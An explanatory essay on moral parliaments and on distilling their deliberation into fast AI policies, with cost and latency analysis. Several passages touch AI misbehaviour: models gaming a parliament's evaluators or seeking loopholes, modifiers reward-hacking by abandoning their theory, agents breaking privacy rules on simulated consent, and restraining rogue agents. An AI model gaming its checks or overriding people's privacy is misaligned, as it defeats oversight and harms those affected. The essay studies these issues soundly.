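# Distilling Moral Parliament Deliberation into Fast AI Policies

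## Moral parliaments, distillation and the real-time problem

A moral parliament is a procedure for deciding what to do when someone doesn't know which moral theory is correct. Each theory that seems plausible is given delegates in an imaginary assembly, with more delegates going to more probable theories. The delegates bargain, then vote, and the person follows the outcome. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with his colleague Toby Ord. AI researchers have since proposed running such assemblies in software, with AI models as delegates, to guide what other AI systems do.

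Debate among the delegates in a moral parliament takes many exchanges, and an AI agent about to delete a file or send a payment can seldom wait for them. One remedy is to hold the debates beforehand and train a single fast model to reproduce their results, keeping the full parliament for hard cases. How much the model can preserve depends on what debate adds to a plain count of opinions, as a simple choice of dinner shows.

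### Kira's dinner

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles rather than about the facts. Someone can know exactly how a farm treats its pigs and still not know whether eating pork is wrong. Her credence in a moral theory is the probability she gives it. A few philosophers think that what she ought to do depends only on the true principles, not on her credences. Others usually reply that people have to choose even though nobody can look up the true principles.

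In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) use the example of a diner, Kira, to compare the possible rules for choosing. She must order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, and would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views. Under Human Welfare, only human wellbeing counts. Under Vertebrate Welfare, pigs count too, but clams hardly count at all. Under Animal Welfare, clams count as well. No Pork is an absolute prohibition on eating pork. Under each of the three welfare views, only the dish that produces the most welfare is permissible.

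| Dish | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Credence that the dish is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permissible | no | no | no | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | no | permissible | no | permissible | 50% |
| Lentil curry | no | no | permissible | permissible | 30% |

The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. Under this rule, Kira orders the pork pie even though she is 60% sure that doing so is wrong. The rule also depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise welfare, and 10% sure of egoism. If she divides her credence in utilitarianism equally among ten varieties, each gets 9%. Egoism then has the highest credence, so she must follow it even though she thinks it is very probably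 false.

My Favourite Option avoids this by comparing dishes instead of theories and choosing the one most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, at 50%. But the rule doesn't account for how wrong a wrong choice would be. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a 51% chance of doing something slightly wrong is surely better than a 49% chance of committing an atrocity, yet My Favourite Option recommends the second because it is more likely to be permissible.

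A third rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, takes the stakes into account. One scores each option under each theory, multiplies each score by the credence in that theory, adds up the products and takes the option with the highest total. Kira's table has no scores, but we can work out when the curry would beat the linguine. Suppose the curry would give Kira less pleasure than the linguine by an amount *p*, which matters on Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare (70% of her credence together), and that eating the linguine does a net harm *h* on Animal Welfare (10%). No Pork is indifferent between the two. Then the curry wins if 0.1 × *h* is greater than 0.7 × *p*, which means the harm must be more than seven times the lost pleasure. That is at least believable for a plate of clams, and Newberry and Ord think Kira would probably choose the curry under this rule.

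The sum works because the welfare theories share a unit. There is no accepted way to convert an absolute prohibition such as No Pork into units of enjoyment. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. Another problem is fanaticism, in which a theory with almost no credence can dominate the calculation if its stakes are high enough. Newberry and Ord give the example of a view on which killing an insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Anyone who gives that view even a little credence would have to organize her life around not killing insects.

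### Delegates, bargaining and a pretended lottery

The parliament is an attempt to account for stakes without putting the theories on a common scale. A theory's power comes only from its number of delegates. Of the 100 delegates in Kira's parliament, 40 represent Human Welfare, 30 Vertebrate Welfare, 10 Animal Welfare and 20 No Pork. Before voting, delegates may trade support on one motion for support on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote.

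Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, because if the option with the most votes always won, a bloc of 51 delegates out of 100 could ignore everyone else. Suppose 60 delegates favour option A and 40 favour option B. Each side rates its own favourite at 1, the other side's at 0, and a compromise, C, at 0.8. Under majority voting, the 60 get everything they want by voting for A, so they have no reason to bargain. Under proportional chances voting, if nobody bargains, the 60 can expect 0.6 and the 40 can expect 0.4, so both do better by agreeing on C. In general, a side gains from a deal when it rates the compromise higher than its own share of the seats. A majority of 95 would therefore insist on something very close to its first choice, while a majority of 55 has good reason to accept a compromise it rates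 much lower.

A real lottery would occasionally select an option that almost nobody supported. Bostrom's remedy is to have the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, and then choose the option with the most votes. In the example, C gets all 100 votes, so no lottery is needed. Newberry and Ord concede that members of a real legislature would soon see through this, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they never find out. That stipulation is harder to justify when the delegates are language models, since a model may well have encountered the trick in its training data.

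The pretence also fails to protect a minority when there is nothing to bargain over, because the protection comes from bargaining. A comment on the LessWrong forum thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes a single decision between two options, A and B. One theory rates A as vastly worse than B, while a slightly more probable theory rates A as a tiny bit better. With no compromise to propose and no second issue to trade on, A wins by a few votes, however terrible it is according to the first theory. The commenter reasonably considers this a bad outcome.

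If the delegates voted for their favourite dishes without talking, the pork pie would get 40 votes and therefore a 40% chance of being chosen under the lottery they believe in. Sixty delegates object strongly to pork, while the 40 who want it would lose only some of Kira's enjoyment by giving it up, so a deal is possible. The Animal Welfare delegates will also try to talk the others out of the clams. Newberry and Ord think it most plausible that everyone settles on lentil curry, the only dish that no delegate strongly objects to.

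They acknowledge that this is a judgement about how the talks would go, because the example has too little detail for a formal verdict. It is easy to make a case for the linguine. It is the first choice of the Vertebrate Welfare delegates, the second choice of the Human Welfare delegates and acceptable to No Pork, which together hold 90 of the 100 seats. The ten Animal Welfare delegates have little to offer the others in return for giving up the linguine, at least within a single vote. So the curry depends on the other delegates accepting small losses, or on the ten having something to trade on another matter.

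Anyone who wants to run a moral parliament has to settle details that the original proposal left open. Bostrom called it far from a complete formal model. He wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates but had not fully specified what that meant, and he had no rule for setting the agenda. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call the approach "extremely underspecified" and replace the voting with a standard solution from bargaining theory. Another known theoretical defect is that the parliament's verdicts across separate choices can form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. Because so many details are unspecified, two programmers could start from the same credences, each build a fair parliament, and reach different verdicts.

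### Parliaments for AI systems

Proposals to put such an assembly inside a machine predate today's language models. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (2018) sketches a "moral council" within an autonomous system, where avatars representing each stakeholder reach an agreement through formal rules of argumentation, without a bargaining model or lottery. Hendrycks and Mazeika brought the moral parliament itself into AI safety with *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which lists an automated version among possible research goals. Sub-agents would submit decisions to an internal parliament that draws on the ethical beliefs of several stakeholders. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect this to be harder to game than a single moral score, because an AI system looking for a loophole would have to find one in several different evaluations at once. A component unsure of its judgement could ask people for help.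 The parliament might also restrain a rogue AI agent faster than a human could, which they think will matter in a world sped up by capable AI.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines a moral parliament directing a powerful AI. Its delegates are 40% utilitarian, 30% Kantian (for whom morality consists of binding rules) and 30% from virtue ethics (for which character comes first). The utilitarians might want to replace humanity with digital minds that produce wellbeing more efficiently. The Kantians would refuse, but have no particular interest in making people happier. The two groups therefore agree to keep humans and maximise their wellbeing. Hendrycks argues that people do better under this deal than under either group alone, though he adds that a parliament would only make catastrophe less likely, not guarantee a good result. Like Newberry and Ord's curry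 example, this is a story about how delegates might behave.

Neither text reports a working system. *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) goes further by designing one for language models. Each delegate has a generator, a modifier and an evaluator. The generator answers a moral question in line with the delegate's theory. The modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers to bring them closer to that theory while keeping them acceptable to the rest. The evaluator scores answers from 0 to 1. Once every modifier has revised every rival answer, the system weights each evaluator's scores by the credence in its theory and picks the answer with the highest weighted total.

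The delegates are supposed to believe that proportional chances voting will decide the outcome, but a weighted sum of scores actually decides it. This is the same as expected choiceworthiness with every theory put on the same scale from 0 to 1. Any compromise the design achieves has to come from the rewriting.

Ouwerx and his co-authors tested the evaluators but not the rewriting. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers to moral questions, with scores that people had assigned for deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and asked each chatbot to score 20 new answers in the same way. For comparison, each chatbot also gave the new answers a single overall score, without seeing examples. The total squared error was lower with separate scores than with a single score, at 2.98 against 4.60 for Claude, 3.39 against 12.23 for Bard, and 3.78 against 10.6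 for ChatGPT.

The comparison makes the parliament look better than it should. One answer in the test set, that lying is wrong even when it hurts nobody, had target scores of 1, 0.1 and 0.8. No single number can match all three, so the comparison method was bound to do badly however well the chatbot understood the question. The comparison method also had no examples to learn from. The experiment is decent evidence that a chatbot can imitate three moral theories' scores after a few dozen examples, but it didn't test negotiation.

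The claim about speed also lacks evidence, since none of the papers in this group reports a timing. Ouwerx and colleagues write that an automated parliament could evaluate an output "almost instantaneously", and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, suggest that AIs could emulate a parliament of stakeholders to make "real-time decisions". Any software parliament is fast compared with a human ethics committee, but AI agents also act at software speed. Even the simple design above, with three delegates, needs at least eighteen model calls per question before any bargaining.

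### Debating first, acting later

Distillation is a standard way to make a slow system fast. A developer trains a model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a slower model or procedure, the teacher. Here the teacher is the parliament. A session is one full run of the parliament on a single question, from proposals to vote, and the verdict is the option it selects. The developer would hold sessions on many cases, record the verdicts, and train the student until its answers agree with them. The developer hopes that the student will also match the verdicts the parliament would have reached on similar cases. After training, the student answers without any delegates.

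The student, or fast model, can be a policy, which takes in a situation and outputs an action. It can also be a classifier that permits or blocks each action another AI system proposes.

In the full design, the fast model learns from parliament sessions held in advance and handles ordinary cases itself, but it escalates a case to a live session if the case is unlike anything in its training or if the stakes are high. This has some precedent in Newberry and Ord, who recommend convening a parliament for choices with non-trivial moral stakes and reasonably clear options, not for every decision. No published system appears to do all of this with delegates who actually negotiate, though researchers have built and tested most of the pieces separately.

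The plan may not work even in principle. *Building Jiminy Cricket* rejects combining stakeholders' moral views ahead of time for a machine that must make its own moral decisions: "the off-line composition of moralities is impossible". That was a reasonable view in 2018, when a designer would have had to write the combined morality down as rules. A model that learns from thousands of debated examples might do better, but it might also learn the wrong lesson from them. If Kira's parliament votes 100 to 0 for curry and another votes 51 to 49 for it, the verdicts are identical, so a student trained only on verdicts cannot tell a consensus from a near tie. Delegates can also invent an option during the session, such as a fourth dish that suits everybody, but a classifier that can only permit or block cannot suggest one.

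Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue in *Accounting for Context* that how moral theories combine should depend on the circumstances, so a parliament's allocation of seats may need to change from case to case. Consequentialist theories, for example, judge actions by their effects and so assume that an agent can predict those effects, which it often cannot. A live parliament could seat fewer consequentialist delegates in such cases. A student model trained on one fixed allocation applies it to every case until someone retrains it.

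Fidelity is how closely the fast model matches what the parliament would have decided, including how the votes would have split. This is easy to check on cases from the training sessions, but the cases that matter are the ones no session has covered. The only direct test for those is to convene the parliament and compare its results with the model's.

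## What a live session costs and when computing verdicts in advance pays

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so how long a session takes depends mostly on how much the delegates say. In a session with D delegates and R rounds, each speech is T tokens long and each delegate writes v tokens per second. The session takes R × T / v seconds if the delegates write each round's speeches simultaneously, or D × R × T / v seconds if they speak in turn so that each can answer the previous speech.

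With five delegates, three rounds, 300-token speeches and 60 tokens a second, the speeches take 15 seconds to generate in parallel or 75 seconds in turn. Both figures are minimums because they leave out the vote, the time spent reading, and any private reasoning before a speech, which can run longer than the speech itself.

Giving a theory extra seats needn't add any time. Kira's parliament had 100 delegates, but the 40 from Human Welfare would all make the same speech, so one model can speak for them and cast 40 votes. For timing purposes, D is therefore the number of theories.

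### Deadlines

Driving has some of the tightest deadlines. The newest driving models take in camera images, write a few words of reasoning and output a path for the car. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, describe one that needs 717 milliseconds per decision, which they consider far too slow for safe driving. Writing the reasoning takes more than a third of that time, though it is only about 16 tokens long. They cut the total to 151 milliseconds. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a target of under 50 milliseconds, while *SV-WAM* (2026) allows half a second for a planner that updates the path twice a second.

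At 60 tokens a second, each delegate can generate 30 tokens in half a second. Over three rounds, that is ten tokens per speech, even if all the delegates generate their speeches in parallel. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 210 metres during the 15-second session.

In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four general-purpose models steer a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre cone course at low speed. The car kept following the last command while the model chose the next one. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt, and it took nearly five minutes. One common failure was that models acted on old camera images. A parliament's verdict could go out of date in the same way, because the situation may change while the delegates are still debating it.

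Faster hardware would help, but fitting the parallel session into half a second would take 1,800 tokens a second, thirty times the speed assumed here. The 4.7-fold speed-up that Li and colleagues achieved would cut the session from 15 seconds to about three. Some of their gain came from drafting several tokens of reasoning at once, which works well because driving models reason in short, predictable phrases. A debate between moral theories is less predictable, so drafting tokens this way would probably save less time.

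A vehicle needs a guaranteed upper limit on delay, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, so a low average delay isn't enough. A developer can guarantee a limit by capping the number of rounds, but the cap may end the talks just before a compromise.

Spoken conversation allows longer delays than driving, but a voice assistant that went silent for 15 seconds would seem broken. Software agents often have no fixed deadline for a single step, but the delays add up. For an agent that makes 200 tool calls in a task, a session before each call would add 50 minutes if the steps within each session ran in parallel, or more than four hours if they ran in turn. Holding sessions for only 5% of the calls would cut the parallel delay to two and a half minutes.

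Distillation has already made driving models much faster. The distilled model in *RT-VLA* (2026) runs 44.8 times faster than the model it is compared with, at similar driving scores, but only 7.9 times faster when it also has to produce language. In *AUGUstus* (2026), choosing an action takes about 74 milliseconds, while writing a 166-token explanation takes about 4.5 seconds. A fast policy can therefore explain itself only after it has acted. Neither system learned from a debate, so these figures are evidence about speed, not about how well a distilled model copies a negotiation.

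### The price of a session

Reading can cost more than writing, because each delegate has to read the earlier speeches before each new round. Suppose the question and instructions take 500 tokens, which each delegate reads every round, and each speech takes 300. Each delegate also reads five speeches (1,500 tokens) before the second round and ten (3,000 tokens) before the third. Over three rounds, each delegate reads 6,000 tokens, so the five together read 30,000 but write only 4,500. With D delegates, R rounds and T tokens per speech, the transcript accounts for D² × T × R(R − 1)/2 of the tokens read, so doubling the number of delegates doubles the writing but quadruples this part of the reading.

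At illustrative prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the session costs 5.25 cents. The trials by Ramabadran and colleagues cost between $0.65 and $1.25 per million tokens overall, at September 2026 list prices. As a rough check, the parliament's 34,500 tokens would cost two to four cents at those rates. Five cents is a reasonable round figure, though private reasoning could multiply the cost.

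### The break-even point

Suppose a developer can either hold a session for every action or pay once to build a fast model. Let *s* be the cost of a session, *f* the cost of a fast answer, *e* the share of cases that the fast model escalates, and *F* the up-front cost of the training sessions and the training itself. For *N* actions, live sessions cost *N* × *s*. The fast model costs *F* + *N* × (*f* + *e* × *s*), because it looks at every case and passes some of them on. The two totals are equal when

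N = F / ((1 − e)s − f)

If *F* is $1,500, *s* is $0.05, *f* is $0.0005 and *e* is 5%, each action saves 4.7 cents and the developer breaks even after about 32,000 actions. One agent taking 100 consequential actions a day would reach that number in most of a year, and a thousand such agents would reach it in about eight hours.

The result isn't very sensitive to the share of cases escalated. The break-even point is about 38,000 actions when the fast model escalates 20% of cases, and about 61,000 when it escalates 50%. The model fails to pay for itself only when it escalates 99% of cases. A high escalation rate slows decisions far more than it raises costs.

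Higher session costs strengthen the case for training only to a limited extent, because the developer has to pay for the training sessions too. Suppose the $1,500 consists of 20,000 sessions at five cents each plus $500 for training. If sessions cost ten times as much, *F* rises to $10,500 and the break-even point falls only to about 22,000 actions. It can't fall below the number of training sessions divided by (1 − *e*), here about 21,000, so a developer who expects only 5,000 decisions would lose money by holding 20,000 sessions to prepare for them. The count toward break-even also starts again whenever the developer changes the credences and has to rerun the sessions.

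The formula assumes that a fast answer is as good as a verdict. Suppose instead that the fast model departs from the parliament in 1% of the cases it answers itself, and that the parliament was right in those cases. Each fast answer saves only about five cents, so an average loss of $5 per mistake would cancel the whole saving. Mistakes might well cost less than that for an agent that sorts email, but a few could cost far more for one that sends payments. For the payments agent, matching the parliament's verdicts therefore matters much more to the economics than the price of tokens.

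Lawmakers face a similar choice between rules and standards. A 30 mph speed limit is a rule, whose content the legislature decides beforehand. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and a court works out what it required after someone has driven. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply, so the case for settling a question in advance grows stronger the more often it comes up. In the formula, *F* corresponds to the cost of drafting the rule, *s* to the cost of a court case and *N* to how often the question arises. The analogy isn't exact, because a live parliament decides before the agent acts and a court decides afterwards.

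Kaplow also argues that people's conduct is more likely to reflect the law when they can easily learn what it requires. The same probably holds for AI agents. If every consultation takes 15 seconds, operators will be tempted to turn consultations off. A rougher answer that the agent always checks may then do more good than a careful one it rarely asks for.

Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is, and a rule can be as detailed as its drafters have the resources to make it. The familiar complaint that rules are crude is about rules with little detail. A speed limit, for example, forbids a dash to the hospital and permits 30 mph in thick fog. A fast model trained on thousands of verdicts is like an extremely detailed rule. Its disadvantage compared with a statute is that nobody can read it, so the only way to find out what it requires is to test it on one case after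 another.

### Resource-rational contractualism

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of economics to moral reasoning in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. Contractualism is the view that what we should do depends on what the people concerned would agree to under fair conditions. Reaching such agreements takes a lot of time and resources, so they propose that an AI system should approximate them, putting in more effort when a case deserves it. Their framework has the same practical problem as a moral parliament, but it is not a theory of moral uncertainty, because its parties are people with interests at stake, whereas a parliament's delegates speak for moral theories.

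The possible methods differ in two ways. The first is how the parties reach agreement: real people bargain, a model simulates the bargaining, or the system reuses an earlier result. The second is what the parties agree on, which can be a single case, the weight each gives to the others' welfare, or a rule for many cases.

| Subject of the agreement | Actual bargaining | Simulated bargaining | Cached results |
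|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | The people affected negotiate | Virtual bargaining: a model works out what they would agree to | Precedents |
| Weights on welfare | A public health body negotiates how to share resources | Implied valuation: a model infers how much weight an action gives each person | Stored welfare weights |
| A rule | A legislature negotiates | Universalization: a model imagines everyone following the rule | Stored rules |

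Negotiating a single case in person, at the top left, comes closest to the ideal and uses the most resources. Applying a stored rule, at the bottom right, uses the fewest and is the least accurate. A software parliament fits best in the top row of the middle column. A fast model trained on its verdicts belongs one column to the right, with the precedents. Levine and colleagues also class ordinary fine-tuning with the precedents, because it gives a model cases paired with judgements and has it produce the judgement that best fits a new case.

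They suggest defining the ideal agreement with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in economics. It selects the arrangement with the highest product of the parties' gains, each measured against not cooperating. If two people gain 5 each, the product is 25, whereas gains of 9 and 1 have the same total but a product of only 9. An arrangement that leaves somebody with no gain scores zero.

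Finding the best arrangement takes effort, so the system chooses a method of reasoning instead. Where *m* is a method, *x* the arrangement it leads to, Δuᵢ the gain to party *i* and *C* the cost of using the method, the system picks the *m* that maximises

E[ ∏ Δuᵢ(x) − C(m, x) ]

The formula uses an expected value, E, because the system is unsure what the parties want. The costs include computation, storing rules and asking people for information. Suppose applying a rule gives an expected product of 20 at a cost of 1, while simulated bargaining gives 25 at a cost of 8. The rule is better, with a net value of 19 compared with 17. If the stakes are ten times higher and the costs stay the same, the products are 200 and 250, and the simulation is better, with a net value of 242 compared with 199.

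Subtracting a cost from the Nash product removes part of its appeal for a moral parliament, which is that the units don't affect which arrangement wins. Without that subtraction, measuring one party's gains on a scale with twice as many points doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the example, doubling one party's scale turns 20 and 25 into 40 and 50, and after the costs are subtracted the simulation now wins by 42 to 39, although nothing real has changed. The parties' gains therefore need a common scale with each other and with the cost of computing. Finding one is difficult for people, and for moral theories it is the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, which the parliament was supposed to avoid. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way of stating the problem.

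One of their ideas for future work closely resembles distilling a parliament. AI debaters would each represent a stakeholder and negotiate outcomes, which a human committee would accept or reject. A developer would then train a model on the accepted outcomes, in effect "caching" them in its weights, or train it to reproduce the reasoning that led to them. The committee adds a safeguard, but having it review 20,000 cases would cost far more than running the sessions.

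In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin, who helped write the original proposal, suggest modifying the framework to centre on impartial deliberation. One reason to favour the change is that in a bargain between self-interested parties, whoever loses least by walking away tends to get the better terms.

### A test with 240 cases

Levine and colleagues tested whether a language model can match its effort to the case. They used 120 easy and 120 hard stories in which an AI agent could break a rule. In one hard story, the agent needs a work email from the private archive of a colleague who is travelling and can't be reached. Without the email, the team loses a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of job security. In one easy story, the agent could save its director about 15 minutes by opening a file of confidential genetic data, but another researcher could lose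 his licence to do genetic research at the university as a result. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard case and obey it in every easy one.

DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini answered each story under four different prompts. A minimal prompt asked only for yes or no. A rule-based prompt told the model to find the most obvious rule and apply it. A virtual bargaining prompt had it list the people affected, think of possible solutions and simulate a negotiation. The fourth prompt told the model to simulate a negotiation only for unusual cases with at least moderate stakes, and to apply a rule otherwise.

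All four prompts led to nearly perfect accuracy on the easy cases. The minimal prompt used very few tokens and was reasonably accurate, though noticeably worse on the hard cases. The rule-based prompt also used few tokens but did badly on the hard cases. Virtual bargaining was nearly perfect on those too, but used the most tokens. The fourth prompt's token use fell in between, because the models usually applied a rule in the easy cases and bargained more often in the hard ones. It helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most. All four models can reason privately before answering, so even a one-word answer may have involved some deliberation.

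The results show that a prompt can get a model to spend more effort on harder cases. They are much weaker evidence that bargaining gives better moral answers. Levine and colleagues wrote the answer key themselves and based it on mutual benefit, which is what the models were prompted to maximise when bargaining. The rule-based prompt was bound to fail the hard cases, because the right answer was always to break the rule. A model could also get full marks without bargaining, by checking whether the benefit was large and the harm small.

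The answers are also debatable. When DeepSeek R1 simulated the negotiation about the archive, it concluded that Chloe would consent, and the answer key agrees. Many people would still object if an AI agent read their private messages because it had simulated their consent.

The experiment also differs in several ways from a distilled parliament. A single model played every party within one answer, so no separate delegates negotiated, and nobody trained a fast model on the results. The bargaining prompt told the models to assume that their answer need not set a precedent, but training a fast model on that answer would make it one.

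### Alternatives to training

If live sessions are too slow, the most obvious alternative to training a model is to shorten them. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Signals Driven Multi-LLM Debate for Efficient and Accurate Reasoning*, let an AI debater skip the debate if it is confident in its first answer, and cut the other debaters' messages down to the passages relevant to their disagreement. On a set of difficult exam questions, this used 53% of the tokens of a normal debate, and accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.8%. A single answer with no debate used 17% of the tokens and was right 37.7% of the time. When the method kept isolated words instead of whole phrases, accuracy fell to 34.5%, below that of the single answer.

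In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use a filter that passes on only the messages that disagree most with each other and with the majority. The filter gave the best average score on all four small models they tested. They also found that debate often adds little to a majority vote among independent answers. For two of the four models, the vote beat ordinary debate on average, by 61.4% to 54.3% and by 73.3% to 72.2%.

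These results transfer only partly to a moral parliament. Exam questions have correct answers, so a confident debater can reasonably leave early, but a delegate who is certain what its theory recommends still has to bargain because the others disagree. Nguyen and colleagues' filter looks more suitable, since it protects minority views from being drowned out by repetition. Skipping the debate and voting would save the most, but in Kira's case it would put the pork pie first. Even if time fell in proportion to tokens, a session at 53% of its former length would still take eight seconds.

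Another option is to run the parliament in the background. The driving system in *AutoMoT* (2026) updates its reasoning less often than its actions, so the car never waits for the reasoning to finish. This cuts the delay per action from 117 to 37 milliseconds. Similarly, an agent that plans to delete some files at the end of an hour's work could convene the parliament at the start. This seems the best choice for decisions that the agent can foresee, but it doesn't help with unexpected ones.

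Written rules take little work to apply, and their great advantage is that people can read and correct them. Someone could draft them from the parliament's verdicts. The rule-based prompt did badly on hard cases, but this was a severe test because it allowed only simple, obvious rules. A longer list with exceptions would do better but take more work to write and check.

The strongest alternative to distillation is a library of precedents. The developer stores each verdict with its vote shares and main arguments, and a general-purpose model looks up the most similar cases before it answers. New verdicts take effect immediately, people can inspect the cases behind a decision, and the developer can quickly delete a bad precedent. When no stored case is similar, a live session can supply a verdict to add to the library, so the developer doesn't have to guess which 20,000 cases will matter.

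Precedents are also cheaper than training a fast model for up to about 286,000 actions. Suppose the model reads the question and three precedents, 2,000 tokens in all, and writes a 50-token answer. At the prices used earlier, that costs about 0.2 cents, more than four times as much as the fast model's answer, but the developer saves the $500 for training. If both approaches use the same 20,000 sessions, precedents break even with live sessions after about 22,000 actions, while the fast model takes about 32,000.

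So training makes sense only when a system must make a very large number of decisions, or when its deadlines are too short for a general-purpose model to read anything, as with a driving computer that has half a second or less. An office agent that takes a few hundred actions a day would do better with precedents.

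## Producing the verdicts a fast model learns from

A library of precedents and a trained fast model both inherit the faults of the parliament sessions that produced them. Training on thousands of verdicts tends to average out random mistakes, but the model still learns any bias the verdicts share. So before training on a verdict, a developer needs to know how much of it came from the moral theories and how much from the procedure.

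### One session as a source of data

Suppose an office agent has instructions to free up storage space and finds a folder of personal photographs that a former employee left behind. The developer writes up the case with two options, deleting the folder or leaving it alone, and seats three delegates: a utilitarian with 40 votes, a Kantian with 35 and a virtue ethicist with 25. (A session could also cover several decisions at once, which would give the delegates more to trade.)

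Each delegate is a language model with a prompt describing its theory. *Silent Arbitration* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, includes a prompt for a strict Kantian. It tells the model that lying, breaking promises and sacrificing innocent people are wrong in themselves, and that "duty, not outcome, decides what is right". A model with this prompt could vote, but it would have trouble negotiating, because the prompt doesn't rank these wrongs or suggest what a Kantian could concede.

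The delegates make proposals and amend them. Here the virtue ethicist suggests a third option: move the folder to an archive, write to the former employee, and delete the folder after 30 days. Each delegate then scores every option from 0 to 1.

| Option | Utilitarian (40 votes) | Kantian (35) | Virtue ethicist (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Leave alone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
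| Archive, write, delete later | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Before the archive came up as a third option, deletion had 40 votes and leaving the folder alone had 60. Under proportional chances voting, the Kantian could expect 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58, the utilitarian 0.46 and the virtue ethicist 0.44. All three rate the archive above those figures, so they all gain by agreeing to support it, and it gets all 100 votes.

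The deal has to be binding, though, because if the other two vote for the archive, the Kantian does better by breaking its promise. Voting to leave the folder alone raises its expected score from 0.7 to 0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.77. The software should therefore record deals and cast the votes accordingly, since a secret ballot would give every delegate a reason to cheat.

What the developer saves from the session limits what a student can learn from it.

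| Record | Use in later training |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Gives the student one target answer per case |
| Vote shares | Let the student tell a consensus from a near tie |
| Each delegate's scores | Let the developer rework the sums for different credences |
| Options added during the session | Teach a policy to propose compromises |
| Reasons | Teach a student to explain itself, if the reasons are sound |
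| Dissent | Marks cases that may deserve a live session |
| Speaking order, wording, model version | Help the developer find verdicts that depended on an accident |

The scores are probably the records most worth keeping, since they take up almost no space and can make a second round of sessions unnecessary. If the developer later decides that the Kantian deserves 50 votes, the scores still show who would benefit from each deal, though not what new options a Kantian with more votes would have proposed.

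### The Automated Moral Parliament

Ouwerx and colleagues' Automated Moral Parliament replaces open debate with a fixed routine for each delegate's generator, modifier and evaluator. With three delegates, the routine goes as follows.

1. Each generator answers the question according to its own theory.
2. The delegates sit in a circle, and each modifier rewrites the answer of the delegate before it.
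3. The answers move one place round the circle and the modifiers rewrite them again. Every answer has now passed through both of the other delegates.
4. The evaluators score every finished answer, and the one with the highest credence-weighted total wins.

Ouwerx and colleagues illustrate this with twenty people stranded on an island with little food. The deontologist answers that everybody should get an equal share. The utilitarian changes this to shares in proportion to the calories people say they need, and the virtue ethicist adds that nobody should lie about their needs. The result is sensible, but the utilitarian's rewrite removes the equal shares. The deontologist cannot restore them, because no modifier edits its own delegate's answer, and the last delegate to edit an answer determines its final form.

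Ouwerx and colleagues plan to train the modifiers by reinforcement learning. A modifier earns reward when its own evaluator scores the rewritten answer highly and when the evaluators' combined score is high. It also earns a bonus if its version has the highest total of the round, but only if its own evaluator's score passes a threshold. Without that threshold, a modifier could earn the bonus by abandoning its theory to score well with the other evaluators. Ouwerx and colleagues also foresee that a modifier could include the old answer but reverse it, by writing that the old answer "would be immoral" and that one should do something else.

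This rewriting is untested. The experiment covered only the evaluators, and its improvements of 35.2% for Claude, 72.3% for Bard and 64.3% for ChatGPT came from a comparison in which the single score was bound to do worse.

The remaining errors were also large. Across 60 scores (20 answers, each judged under three theories), Claude was typically off by 0.22 and ChatGPT by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the photographs case, the Kantian's scores for its top two options differ by only 0.2, so errors of that size could easily reverse their order. Some of the error may come from the human scores. The 40 examples the chatbots learned from include two nearly identical questions about breaking a promise, with the same answer, but the virtue ethics score is 0.8 for the first and 0.6 for the second.

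### Changing who sits on the panel

ADEPT, a system by Hazem Zohny of Oxford's Uehiro Institute, did run debates between moral theories. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, set it a hospital problem in which 58 patients will need ventilators within 72 hours and only 32 machines are available. Six personas, all played by OpenAI's o3 model, had to choose one of four rules:

- **Reassessment:** ventilators go to the patients most likely to survive, and doctors can move a machine to someone else if a patient gets worse.
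- **Lottery:** patients are ranked by prognosis, and a lottery that favours deprived areas and front-line health staff breaks ties.
- **One-shot:** nobody loses a ventilator for another patient's benefit.
- **Essential workers:** like reassessment, but with extra points for key workers.

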